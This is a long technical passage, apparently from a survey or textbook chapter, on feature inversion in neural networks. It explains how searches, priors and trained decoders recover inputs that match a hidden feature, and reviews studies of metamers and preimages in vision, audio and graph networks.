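The update rule also affects which match the search returns. Many searches use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each input's step by the recent size of its gradients. Suppose a single unit computes x1 + 2x2, the target is 5, and the search starts at (0, 0). Plain gradient descent moves the second input twice as fast as the first and ends at (1, 2). Adam moves both at the same speed and ends at about (1.67, 1.67). Both results match the target, but only (1, 2) is the match closest to the start, so the end-point formula does not hold for Adam.

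*Hypersolid* (2026), a paper on learning image features, still uses these penalties when it inverts features, with a total-variation weight of 2 and jitter of up to 32 pixels. The search starts with a 28 by 28 pixel image and enlarges it in stages to 224 by 224, so it settles the broad layout before adding detail. It measures the mismatch by cosine distance, which ignores the length of the feature, so a candidate whose feature is exactly twice the target counts as a perfect match.

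### What Mahendran and Vedaldi found at each layer

In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 20 successive stages of a copy of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, for 100 photographs. They searched using gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and ran a few hundred steps before reducing the step size. They repeated the search with total-variation weights of 0.5, 5 and 50. To measure the error, they divided the distance between the photograph's feature and the reconstruction's feature by the average distance between the features of different photographs.

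At the first stage, the average error was 10.0 per cent with the weakest penalty and 40.8 per cent with the strongest. At the last stage, which has 1,000 numbers, the errors were 5.3 and 8.5 per cent. A strong penalty makes the match much worse for early stages but only slightly worse for late ones. The chosen penalty was 0.5 for the first six stages, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight, based partly on the errors and partly on how meaningful the pictures looked.

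With these settings, reconstructions from the first few layers were nearly the same as the original photograph, and those from later convolutional layers were increasingly fuzzy. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers near the end showed arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph. For a flamingo, the last two stages produced several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. With a much weaker penalty, the images still matched the deep layers' features very accurately but barely resembled anything natural. The recognisable flamingo parts therefore depend on the penalty as well as on the feature.

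The penalty also helped on HOG, a hand-designed descriptor. The new search had an average error of 28 per cent, against 66 per cent for the trained method of Vondrick and colleagues, who had found direct optimisation no better than their method. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the improvement to the penalty and their use of exact derivatives.

In the 2016 version, Mahendran and Vedaldi used an optimizer related to Adam for 300 steps with jitter, then for 50 more without it at a tenth of the step size. They limited the jitter to about a quarter of the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the feature. To test the effect of the starting point, they ran 24 searches from different noise for each of 24 photographs. Except with the strongest penalty, the errors of the 24 results typically had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. They concluded that the results for one photograph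 were equally good matches, so the differences between the pictures reflect what the layer discards more than failures of the search.

These differences grew with depth. In VGG-VD-16, another image classifier, reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer showed the bird's legs in different positions. Reconstructions of an abstract painting kept its texture but moved the corners and changed the number of edges and the colours of the patches. In a reconstruction from a fully connected layer, a monkey's eye was about 20 per cent larger than in the original.

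To check whether the penalties made the pictures easier to understand, researchers showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions made with no penalty, a weak one or a strong one. People found at least a weak penalty better than none, and strongly preferred the strong one for very deep layers. This is evidence only about legibility, not about whether the clearer picture is closer to the source, because the participants did not compare the two.

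### Shu's baseline

Shu searched for matching inputs on ResNet18 and measured both how well each result matched the target feature and how closely it resembled the source image. The target feature, taken from the end of the network's last main stage, has 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 numbers, a sixth of the 150,528 in the image. At least 125,440 independent directions of change in the image therefore leave the feature unchanged to first order. For each of 16 photographs, Shu ran 2,000 steps of Adam from each of three noise images, with a learning rate of 0.05, a total-variation weight of 0.1, a squared-norm weight of 0.001 and jitter of up to four pixels. In an earlier trial with 1,000 to 3,000 steps, running longer changed little. Each search took about 24 seconds.

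These searches produced the re-encoding match of 0.958 and the pixel similarity to the source of 0.035 mentioned earlier. Different starts gave largely different images, with a similarity of only 0.101 to each other.

The value of 0.101 also suggests that the results shared something besides the source. If two results resembled each other only because each had a similarity of 0.035 to the source, their similarity to each other would be about 0.035 × 0.035, or 0.001. The measured value is about a hundred times larger. The network or the penalties may impose their own patterns, or the results may share content from the photograph that a pixel comparison misses.

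Pixel cosine misses many similarities that a person would see. A row of pixels with the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and the same row shifted by one pixel have a cosine of −1, though both show the same stripes. Mahendran and Vedaldi's deep reconstructions, with displaced and enlarged parts, could also score close to zero while still being recognisable. The value of 0.035 rules out a faithful copy, but the images could still show the same kind of object.

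The match was not exact either. A cosine of 0.958 corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees between the two features, so the returned images are preimages only within a fairly loose tolerance. Some of their distance from the source may come from this mismatch, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of having many exact matches. It also used only one setting of the penalties, so it does not show how close a better-tuned search could come.

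The choice of layer probably matters most. Onoo and colleagues ran their VGG19 searches for 10,000 steps, using an untrained network to generate the image. They also tried searching directly over pixels from a random start, with no penalty, and report that their findings held. To measure how precisely each layer's feature determines the photograph, they added noise to the target until the recovered picture fell outside their threshold. On average, the noise could move the feature by a correlation distance of 0.81 at the first layer, but only 0.11 at the thirteenth of the 16 convolutional layers. Shu's target is at the deep end of its network, where a search is least likely to return the source.

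## Checking for other inputs that match

A search returns a single input, and some of its content comes from the starting point and the penalties. To tell which parts come from the feature, a researcher can compare several inputs that match the same target. The feature may encode whatever they all share, while details that vary among them have little or no effect on it.

Differences between matching inputs are stronger evidence than similarities. If one matching input shows a brown dog and another shows a grey dog, the feature does not determine the dog's colour. If twenty matches all show a brown dog, the feature may determine the colour, or the searches may all have missed a match with a grey dog.

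### Running the check

1. Choose a tolerance, meaning how close a feature must come to the target to count as a match.
2. Run the search from several unrelated starting points and discard every result outside the tolerance.
3. Run it again with an extra term that rewards a difference from the matches already found.
4. Compare the matches with each other and with the source input.

The two-unit network, which computes max(0, x1 + x2) and max(0, x2 − x3), shows why the starting points must be unrelated. For the target feature (3, 0), the searches that started from (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5) both kept the third input at 5. Someone who compared only those two results would wrongly conclude that the feature determines the third input.

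Rewarding matches for differing from each other avoids this mistake. Suppose each input must lie between 0 and 4, and the first match is (2, 1, 1). The match farthest from it is (0, 3, 4). The next match, chosen to be as far as possible from the nearer of those two, is (3, 0, 4). Across the three matches, the first input ranges from 0 to 3 and the third from 1 to 4, but the first two always add up to 3.

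Agreement between runs is weak evidence if they all use the same penalty. For a linear map A and a penalty of λ times the squared norm, the objective has exactly one minimum, (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀh. Every run that converges ends there, even if A discards almost everything about the input. Similarly, in the two-unit network with a penalty weight of 0.1, the searches from (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5) both end at about (1.85, 0.97, 0.88). A researcher might conclude that the feature determines all three inputs, when infinitely many inputs match and the penalty led both searches to the same one. Repeating the check with a different penalty, and with none, therefore helps.

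### How close is close enough

A loose tolerance makes a feature appear to discard more information than it does. Two inputs can differ greatly in a direction the network responds to only weakly, and both will still count as matches.

Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, set the tolerance by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the source photograph, whose pixel values lay between 0 and 1, and measuring how far this moved the feature. Any input whose feature came closer to the target than that counted as a good match. The rule is easy to interpret, because a match has to come closer to the target feature than a slightly noisy copy of the photograph does, but it is lenient for a network that reacts strongly to noise.

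Badger also showed that two inputs with nearly the same feature can be far apart even when the map is injective. The test used a small fully connected network with three layers, no ReLU and 2,523 units in each layer, as many as there were numbers in the picture. Matrix algebra can invert such a network exactly. After adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 to the output, Badger recovered inputs that were more than a million times as far from the source as a slightly noisy copy of the source was. Yet their outputs were closer to the target than the copy's output was.

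Running the search for longer can show whether a feature ignores something in the input or records it faintly, if one tracks how far the candidate's feature is from the target and how far the candidate is from the source. In Badger's networks with a first layer of 1,000 or 2,000 units, fewer than the 2,523 numbers in the picture, the candidate's feature kept getting closer to the target but the candidate got no closer to the source. When every layer had at least 2,523 units, the candidate approached the source too, although deeper networks needed more steps.

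In an untrained ResNet50, the feature distance fell while the distance to the source photograph grew, both at an early stage of the network and at the last one. Badger found evidence of the same problem at the last stage after training. Slow convergence alone would not move the image away from the source, so these results suggest that the features have many exact or nearly exact preimages.

The trained network lost more detail with depth. Badger inverted its features for a photograph of a Dalmatian. The images recovered from the first three stages kept the dog's spots, while those from the last two showed the general outline of a dog with different spots. In the untrained network the spots disappeared at the fourth stage, although that stage outputs over 369,000 numbers and the photograph has 268,203. Comparing these counts is misleading because an inactive unit supplies only an inequality.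 About 73 per cent of the stage's units would have to be active to supply as many equations as there are unknowns.

Badger argues that, if ReLU switches off half of each layer's units, every layer must be twice as wide as the one before to keep all the information, but this seems too strict. If the input has n numbers and n units are active in the first layer, the second layer's inputs can vary in only n directions near that photograph. A second layer of about 2n units, with n active, can therefore also keep all the information.

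Matches can also share patterns that come from the network's training. Badger trained a ResNet50 to sort 10,000 images of random noise into 100 arbitrary classes, then inverted its features for a photograph of a Tesla coil. Features from the middle and deep stages gave pictures almost indistinguishable from the training noise. Inverting the features of a few unrelated photographs in the same network is a useful control, because anything that also appears in those results is not specific to the feature under study.

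### Searching for matches that differ

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, extended their earlier work on HOG to return several inversions of one feature. They wanted images x₁ to x_N that minimise

Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − h‖² + γ Σ S(xᵢ, xⱼ), with S(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (xᵢᵀ A xⱼ)²

The first sum measures how badly the images match the target, and the second measures how similar each pair of images is. Increasing γ gives more varied images that match less well. Depending on the matrix A, the second sum can compare the images' colours pixel by pixel, their average colours, their edges, or only one region. Because S is a square, an image and its photographic negative count as similar.

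They minimised an approximation because the full objective is hard to optimise. They used millions of image patches to learn a dictionary of image fragments, each paired with a fragment of a feature. To invert a target feature, they found a combination of a few feature fragments that added up to it, then combined the paired image fragments in the same way. They computed the inversions one at a time, penalising each for similarity to the earlier ones.

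They tested this on features from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, for 2,000 image regions that contained objects. The inversions were blurry but resembled the originals in rough shape and colour. Rewarding differences in average colour slightly changed the hue of a cat, a floor and some grass. Rewarding differences in edges moved the outlines of a bird and a person, often only a little. For a given distance between the features of two inversions, rewarding colour differences produced the most varied images.

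A simpler method, adding random noise to the target and inverting it again, often returned nearly identical pictures. This did not mean that only one image matched the feature, because the method that found different images used the same dictionary. Another alternative, which barred fragments used in the first inversion, gave different pictures, but their features did not match the target.

We can test the method on HOG because we know from its design some of what it discards. HOG counts edge directions within small blocks, so an edge can move a short distance inside a block without changing the descriptor. With the edge term, the search found this variation, returning pictures of a man whose head shifted slightly from one to the next. But the search can find only differences that the dictionary can express and A rewards, so the feature may allow a lot of variation even when the search finds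 little.

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from a source photograph, such as one of a goose, and moved it towards a photograph chosen in advance from another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. At each step they took the difference between the terrier photograph and the current image and subtracted the part that lay along the gradient of the classification loss. Moving the image along the remaining difference hardly changed the confidence. They moved a fraction of the way along it, added a small correction that raised the confidence, and stopped if the confidence had dropped by more than a set amount.

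They ran this walk from about 1,000 ImageNet source photographs, with five target photographs for each. For a standard ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square error of 0.008, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. The final images looked like their targets to a person, but the network still gave them the source's class with high confidence. Its confidence in that class also averaged 0.96 along the straight line between the source and the final image.

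This result is limited evidence about features, because the walk kept only one number constant, the confidence in one class, which leaves all but one of the directions at each point free. A hidden feature has many more numbers, so its preimage set is usually much smaller. To keep a feature constant, each step would remove the movement that changes any of its numbers, leaving (I − J⁺J)(t − x), where t is the image to move towards and J is the feature's Jacobian at x. In the two-unit network, a walk from (2, 1, 3) towards (0, 4, 4) ends at (−0.5, 3.5, 4), the input with the feature (3, 0) that is closest to that destination. A researcher could use such a walk to test how far one named property, such as a dog's breed, can change before the feature does.

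### What people recognise in the matches

The comparison in the last step requires judging what matching inputs have in common. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) left that judgement to people. They started from white noise and searched for an image with the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. They then asked about 20 people per experiment to assign the image to one of 16 categories.

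The metamers were generated without a prior, because a prior can make an image look natural regardless of what information the network discards. On three measures, a metamer's activations had to match the photograph's much more closely than the activations of randomly paired training examples matched each other. The network also had to assign both images the same class.

The study tested ten image classifiers. Metamers from the early stages generally looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell at deeper stages and came close to chance, 1 in 16, at the last ones. The networks classified the same metamers as well as they classified the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. How closely a metamer matched did not predict how well people recognised it, so imperfect optimisation does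 not explain the result.

Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results. Participants heard two-second clips and chose, from 793 words, the one spoken in the middle of each clip. They did much worse on late-stage metamers, which sounded like noise. The problem did not depend on training with labelled categories, since networks trained without labels also had late-stage metamers that people could hardly recognise.

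Late features can still contain information about the object when an image that matches them looks like noise. A noise-like metamer of a dog photograph has almost the same activations as the photograph, and the network classifies both as a dog. The two images therefore share something that the network uses and people do not notice. A researcher who had found only the noise-like image could not have told from its appearance that the original showed a dog, or what information about the dog the feature keeps.

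Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Each step of this training finds a small change to an image that pushes the network towards a wrong class, and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. For all five adversarially trained image networks that Feather and colleagues first tested, people recognised the metamers significantly better than those of the standard network. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still could not fully recognise metamers from the late layers of any network, and they chose from only 16 categories, which gives higher scores than an open question would.

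Resistance to adversarial changes does not seem to be what makes metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted such changes better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31). Feather and colleagues also modified AlexNet in two ways. One version filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution, and the other began with a fixed stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The two versions resisted adversarial changes equally well, but people recognised the first version's metamers much better.

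When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty (total variation) and a limit on pixel values to the search on a standard AlexNet, people recognised more of the metamers, but not as many as from the adversarially trained network. The standard network and its target features did not change, so the improvement came from these additions.

Adversarial training can remove many noise-like matches for a layer and still leave a broad region of images with the same class. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured a network's confidence in the source's class across triangles formed by a source photograph and two of the final images from their walks. Average confidence was 0.56 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.83 for an adversarially trained one, so the class extended over more of the space between dissimilar images in the second network. This is compatible with the findings of Feather and colleagues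 because the methods differed. Feather and colleagues matched a whole layer starting from noise, while the walks kept confidence in one class constant and moved toward real photographs.

Recognition is also a coarser test than the traditional one for metamers, in which people try to tell two stimuli apart. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) point out in *MAME* that generating images from a network and showing them to people measures human metamers only indirectly. They start with a reference image, change it in directions taken from a network, and use each person's answers to decide how far to go next. Because the method maps what people fail to distinguish, the network doesn't have to agree with human vision already.

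### Matching several networks, and matching graphs

Feather and colleagues found that other networks also usually misclassified metamers generated from late stages of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 stages of various image networks, the metamers people recognised best were also the ones other networks recognised best. The researchers concluded that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

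*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* uses this finding to look for what networks have in common. Its search matches one image to several networks in turn, taking 10 steps on each and 40,000 in total. The targets are at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth. The metamers are scored by how often around 25 networks not used in the search give the same class. The average was 0.48 for the early targets, 0.55 for the middle ones and 0.42 for the late ones, while earlier experiments had usually scored below 0.2. The study did not test people, so the evidence that these images are easier for people to recognise comes from the earlier correlation and from looking at examples.

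The type of network also mattered. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers for late layers, but groups of standard vision transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

An image that matches several networks lies in the overlap of their preimage sets, which is never larger than any one of the sets. Suppose a second network has one unit that computes max(0, x1 + x3), which gives 5 for the source (2, 1, 3). Inputs that match both networks must satisfy x1 + x2 = 3 and x1 + x3 = 5, so the half-plane of preimages shrinks to a line. Images found this way will tend to be closer to the source, but the first network still discards as much as before.

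Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, applied the check to networks that process graphs, which consist of linked nodes, such as scientific papers, each with its own list of numbers. They kept the links fixed, started from random node values and adjusted them to match the first layer's activations for the original values. They tested six network designs on five datasets. For GCN, a standard design, the resulting node values on the Cora dataset had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals, but the network predicted the same label for 96 per cent of nodes. On PubMed the figures were 0.22 and 99.9 per cent.

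When Xu and colleagues matched deeper layers, the gap between input similarity and label agreement widened. It narrowed when they used wider layers, adversarial training, skip connections, or an activation function that, unlike ReLU, does not set all negative values to zero. This fits the counting argument for null spaces, since most of these changes are meant to raise the rank of the Jacobian.

They also tried to find metamers by changing the links. The search returned graphs with almost the same structure as the originals, but the labels agreed for only about 80 per cent of nodes. They concluded that such metamers do not exist for the two designs they tested, but a failed search does not prove this. Links are either present or absent, which makes gradient descent difficult, so the search may have missed a match.

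### Recovering a photograph from a damaged feature

All these studies found inputs that share a feature and look different. Onoo and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their searches recovered photographs from VGG19 features with heavy noise added. In the lower layers, the searches still worked when the noisy feature was at a correlation distance of 0.7 from the original, which takes noise with about ten times the feature's variance. They found a similar pattern in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer, and in the lower layers of CLIP, although some CLIP searches returned a picture of one uniform colour.

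Redundancy helps explain this. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the first layer of VGG19 produces 3,211,264 numbers, about 21 for each number in the input. If many units record the same part of the picture and each has its own random error, a search that fits them all averages out much of the error. Most of the noise also moves the feature in directions that no change to the image could produce, so the search cannot fit it.

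In these results, many features lead to one input. This is the reverse of metamers, which are many inputs that produce one feature, but both can occur in the same network. In the two-unit network, no input produces (3, −1) or (3, −2), because ReLU never outputs a negative number. The closest feature a search for either target can reach is (3, 0), so both lead to the same feature as a search for (3, 0) itself. Infinitely many inputs produce that feature, so recovering it from a damaged copy does not show which of them was the source.

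The difference between the findings also depends on the layer, since Feather and colleagues' metamers for early layers resemble the original too. In VGG19, the largest perturbation that still allowed recovery averaged 0.73 at the fifth convolutional layer, 0.40 at the ninth and, as already mentioned, 0.11 at the thirteenth. The values at the deeper layers varied greatly between photographs.

The regulariser matters as well, because the untrained network that generated Onoo and colleagues' images favours pictures without fine speckle. To measure its contribution, they added noise to the photographs themselves and used the generator to clean them up, without any classifier. It tolerated an average perturbation of 0.32. Recovery from the lower and middle layers tolerated much more, so the generator alone cannot account for those results. At the thirteenth layer, recovery tolerated less noise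 than the generator did on pixels, so the result there provides little evidence about redundancy.

Onoo and colleagues could not recover images of random noise from any layer, and the tolerance was zero at every layer. They interpret this as a sign that the network represents familiar images more robustly. The generator may also explain the result, because a generator that resists speckle would have trouble producing a noise image even from a perfect feature. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

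Finally, the measures of success differ. Onoo and colleagues' threshold, a pixel correlation of 0.9, leaves about 19 per cent of the variation in one image unexplained by the other. Most of the variation in a photograph comes from large light and dark areas, so a reconstruction can pass while its fine texture is wrong. If success is instead judged by whether people recognise the content, a reconstruction can pass when its pixels hardly correlate with the original, for example because a dog has moved and changed colour.

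Onoo and colleagues' definition requires every input that best matches a perturbed feature to be close to the source. Each search returns only one input, so a successful recovery does not rule out a very different match. Their penalty-free searches over pixels make such a match less likely for the lower layers, because a search that is not given the photograph would be unlikely to end near it if many other matches were available. A proper test would need to add a term that rewards distance from the photograph and check whether the search can still match the feature.

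## Adding a prior or a trained decoder

A search with no preference among matching inputs often returns one that looks like noise. A prior steers the search towards the kind of input the network normally receives. The result usually looks much better, which makes it harder to tell which of its details come from the feature.

### Weighting the matches by how common they are

Let p(x) be the probability that the network receives the input x. Once we know that the feature is h, we can rule out every input with a different feature, and the remaining inputs keep their relative frequencies:

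p(x | h) = p(x) / (the sum of p over all preimages of h), if f(x) = h

p(x | h) = 0, otherwise

This is the conditional distribution of the input given the feature. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose that exactly three images, A, B and C, produce the same feature, and that when the network computes this feature, the input is A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. The most probable preimage is A. The average preimage is a blend in which each pixel is 0.7 times its value in A, plus 0.2 times its value in B, plus 0.1 times its value in C. A random sample is A, B or C, with the same probabilities as the inputs.

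| Source | Share of occasions | Most probable preimage is the source | Random sample is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Overall | | 70% | 54% |

The last figure is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. A search with a perfect prior always returns A, so it is wrong for every B and C, which together make up 30 per cent of sources. Sampling is wrong more often, but repeated samples show that B and C exist and how common they are.

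The average of the preimages may not be a preimage. If f(x) = |x| and the target is 2, with the preimages 2 and −2 equally common, their average is 0, whose feature is 0. Yet the average has the lowest mean squared error of any answer. It is always off by 2, so its mean squared error is 4. A random sample is exact half the time and off by 4 the other half, so its mean squared error is 8. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) notes that the mean squared error of sampling is always exactly twice the minimum. The minimum is the variance of the inputs that share the feature. The original input and the sample are independent draws from that distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice its variance.

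In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the average does match the feature, because any average of preimages of a single ReLU layer is also a preimage. Computing |x| takes a second layer to add max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an average of preimages of a two-layer network may not be a preimage.

The most probable input can also be unlike the inputs that usually occur. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which practically never happens. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) gives the extreme case of a source that produces a completely black image 1 per cent of the time and otherwise draws from a continuous distribution. Each individual image from the continuous part has zero probability, so a method that returns the most probable image always returns the black one and is wrong 99 per cent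 of the time. A search with a hand-made penalty has the same weakness, because adding λR(x) to the mismatch amounts to seeking the most probable input under a rough prior. In *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* (2021), randomly sampled restorations were sharper than the most probable or the average restoration and kept more of the properties of natural images.

### How the commonest kind of input takes over

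Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, using heavily shrunken photographs of cats and dogs. The shrunken photograph corresponds to the feature, since many photographs shrink to the same few pixels. They used PULSE, which searches the outputs of an image generator for one that matches the shrunken photograph. When 80 per cent of the data were dogs, PULSE reconstructed 80 per cent of the cats as dogs and only 2 per cent of the dogs as cats. When 80 per cent were cats, it reconstructed 98 per cent of the dogs as cats and 1 per cent of the cats as dogs.

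They explain this with a short calculation. Suppose that even the most cat-like small picture is only twice as likely to come from a given cat as from a given dog. If 80 per cent of the animals are dogs, the probability that the source is a dog is at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3. A method that always chooses the likelier animal therefore never returns a cat.

Random sampling made about as many errors on cats as on dogs. The three-image example has the same symmetry. The source is A and sampling returns B in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent of cases, and the source is B and sampling returns A in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 per cent.

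Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, proved that sampling from p(x | h) is the only way to produce outputs that all match the feature h and together have the same distribution as natural inputs. By Bayes' rule, if the outputs have the right p(x) and each has the feature it was decoded from, then p(x | h) must also be right. A decoder that returns one fixed image per feature therefore cannot meet both conditions unless the feature already identifies the image.

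Such a decoder can hide this failure by being extremely sensitive to its input. In an example from Ohayon and colleagues, the source is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and the decoder receives only the first coordinate, y. It returns √(1 − y²) sin(50y) as the second. The outputs zigzag across the disc and look like random points, but changing y by about 0.06 can move the output from the top of the disc to the bottom. Someone with a single sharp reconstruction can check for this sensitivity by changing the target feature very slightly and decoding again.

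### Decoders that return an average

A decoder is a network trained to turn features into inputs, and it learns its prior from the training examples. Dosovitskiy and Brox wanted p(x | h) in 2015 but could not compute it. Instead, they trained their decoder to minimise the squared pixel error on photographs from the labelled image collection ImageNet. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average preimage. For |x| and the target 2, the preimages are 2 and −2. If they are equally likely, the expected squared error of an answer c is ½(c − 2)² + ½(c + 2)² = c² + 4, which is smallest at c = 0.

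For photographs, averaging produces blur wherever the feature does not determine the position of a detail. Dosovitskiy and Brox took the amount of blur as a sign of how much information a layer discards. Their decoder took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

Their experiments with hand-designed descriptors show that a learned prior can supply information missing from the features. They computed HOG and two other descriptors from greyscale pictures, so the features contained no colour, but trained the decoders to produce colour photographs. Like the method of Vondrick and colleagues, the decoders often got the colours of grass and sky right, but they left some people grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour. The three decoders typically agreed on the colours, which must be because they learned from the same photographs, since the features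 contained no colour.

In another of their experiments, colour did come from the feature. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue, and inverted the last layer of AlexNet for each version. They concluded that even this layer preserves colour precisely. A prior alone would probably not produce a blue apple.

In later work, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained a decoder to minimise a sum of three terms:

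λ₁ ‖C(x̂) − C(x)‖² − λ₂ log D(x̂) + λ₃ ‖x̂ − x‖²

Here x is the source photograph, x̂ is the decoder's output and C(x) is the feature of x at a chosen layer of an existing network. The discriminator D is a network trained alongside the decoder to tell the decoder's outputs from real photographs, and D(x̂) is the probability it gives that x̂ is real. The first term rewards similar content, the second (the adversarial loss) rewards realism, and the third makes training more stable.

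Training with pixel error alone produced blurred images. Adding the adversarial loss made them sharp, but they showed objects that were not in the source, because any natural-looking picture that roughly matched the blur scored well. Removing only the adversarial loss made the images very noisy.

The errors for AlexNet's first fully connected layer show the trade-off between resembling the source image and matching its feature. An error of 100 per cent equals the average distance between two different test images.

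| Method | Error in the image | Error in the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Search with a hand-made penalty | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on pixel error alone | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder trained on all three terms | 55% | 48% |

The decoder trained on pixel error produced the image closest to the source, but that image's feature was not much closer to the target than an unrelated photograph's feature was. This real network has the same problem as the |x| example.

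The improved decoder still returned one image per feature. Dosovitskiy and Brox say that giving it random noise as an extra input would not have produced varied images, because the training objective does not reward variety and the training data contain only one image for each feature.

### Decoders that sample

In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018) trained a network to represent p(x | h) itself. The network generates an image one pixel value at a time, predicting each value's distribution from the feature and the values generated so far. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the real source image. Training on squared error is the special case in which p(x | h) is modeled as a normal distribution centered on a single predicted image and equally wide in every direction.

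They applied it to a classifier of handwritten digits that appear at different positions and angles. The classifier pools over all positions at one step. A decoder trained on squared error returned only a blur. The samples showed digits that changed position but kept their style and rotation, which revealed, as the blur could not, that the feature had lost the position and kept the rest.

Nash and colleagues also passed their samples back through the classifiers. For small colour photographs and a fully connected layer, a sample's feature was on average 0.74 from the target, while the closest training image was 0.53 away. The closest of ten samples was 0.58 away. The learned distribution therefore only approximated p(x | h), and many of its samples did not match the target feature closely.

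More recent decoders use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses MiniSD, a diffusion model that turns text into images of 256 by 256 pixels, with its weights fixed. It adds a trainable copy of some of MiniSD's blocks, which takes in the feature and adds its output to that of the original blocks. The weights of the layers that connect the copy start at zero, so the generator behaves normally when training begins.

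The method uses the last feature that still records position. In ResNet50 this is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The method enlarges the grid to 32 by 32 by interpolation, and a small convolutional network converts it to 320 numbers per position. The text prompt is the same for every image and does not describe its content. A separate decoder was trained for each of three classifiers: ResNet50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and the vision transformer SwinV2. Training each decoder took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors. The training loss measures only how accurately the decoder predicts the noise added to photographs. It does not compare the output's feature with the target feature, so the decoder learns to match the target only indirectly.

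To test the decoders, they inverted the features of 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet class. They also trained decoders that received only the average of the feature over all positions.

| Classifier and feature | Cosine similarity to the target | Same top class as the source | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, full grid | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ResNet50, averaged | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt, full grid | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
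| ConvNeXt, averaged | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2, full grid | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| SwinV2, averaged | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

The cosine similarity is the median over grid positions. FID measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real photographs, and lower is better. The full grid gave much better results on every measure.

Neukirch and colleagues call the match with the target features very good for the two newer classifiers, but a cosine similarity of 0.61 is an angle of about 52 degrees. Shu's search reached 0.958 on a similar layer of ResNet18, though the two figures may not be directly comparable. Measured by cosine similarity, the images from *FeatInv* are preimages only within a very loose tolerance.

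Agreement on the class is also limited evidence that an image resembles its source. As a baseline, Neukirch and colleagues gave MiniSD only the name of each class, with no feature. ResNet50 assigned 68 per cent of these images to the named class, compared with 63 per cent agreement for images made from its own features. ConvNeXt and SwinV2 assigned 71 and 72 per cent to the named class, somewhat below their results with features. The comparison is rough because the baseline counts agreement with the name in the prompt, while the main test counts agreement with the classifier's prediction for the source. Still, a typical picture of the right kind of object would score about as well. The images made from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 features provide better evidence because they resembled the sources in layout, colours and fine detail, which a class name does not specify.

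The images also transferred well between classifiers. ResNet50 assigned the source image's class to 72 per cent of the images made from ConvNeXt features. Feather and colleagues had earlier used no prior and found that other networks usually misclassified late-stage metamers. A prior over natural images excludes most of the odd matches that only one network classifies correctly.

### Telling the prior's details from the feature's

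In *What Your Features Reveal* (2025), Ren, He and colleagues built a two-stage decoder, which makes the prior's contribution easier to see. The first stage converts a feature into the compressed code that an image generator uses. Decoding this code directly gives a blurry picture. The second stage passes the code through an adapted diffusion model in a single step to make the picture more realistic. For a late convolutional layer of AlexNet, the second stage raised pixel accuracy only from 20.5 to 20.6 decibels (higher is better), but the share of pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly rose from 5.7 to 28.8 per cent.

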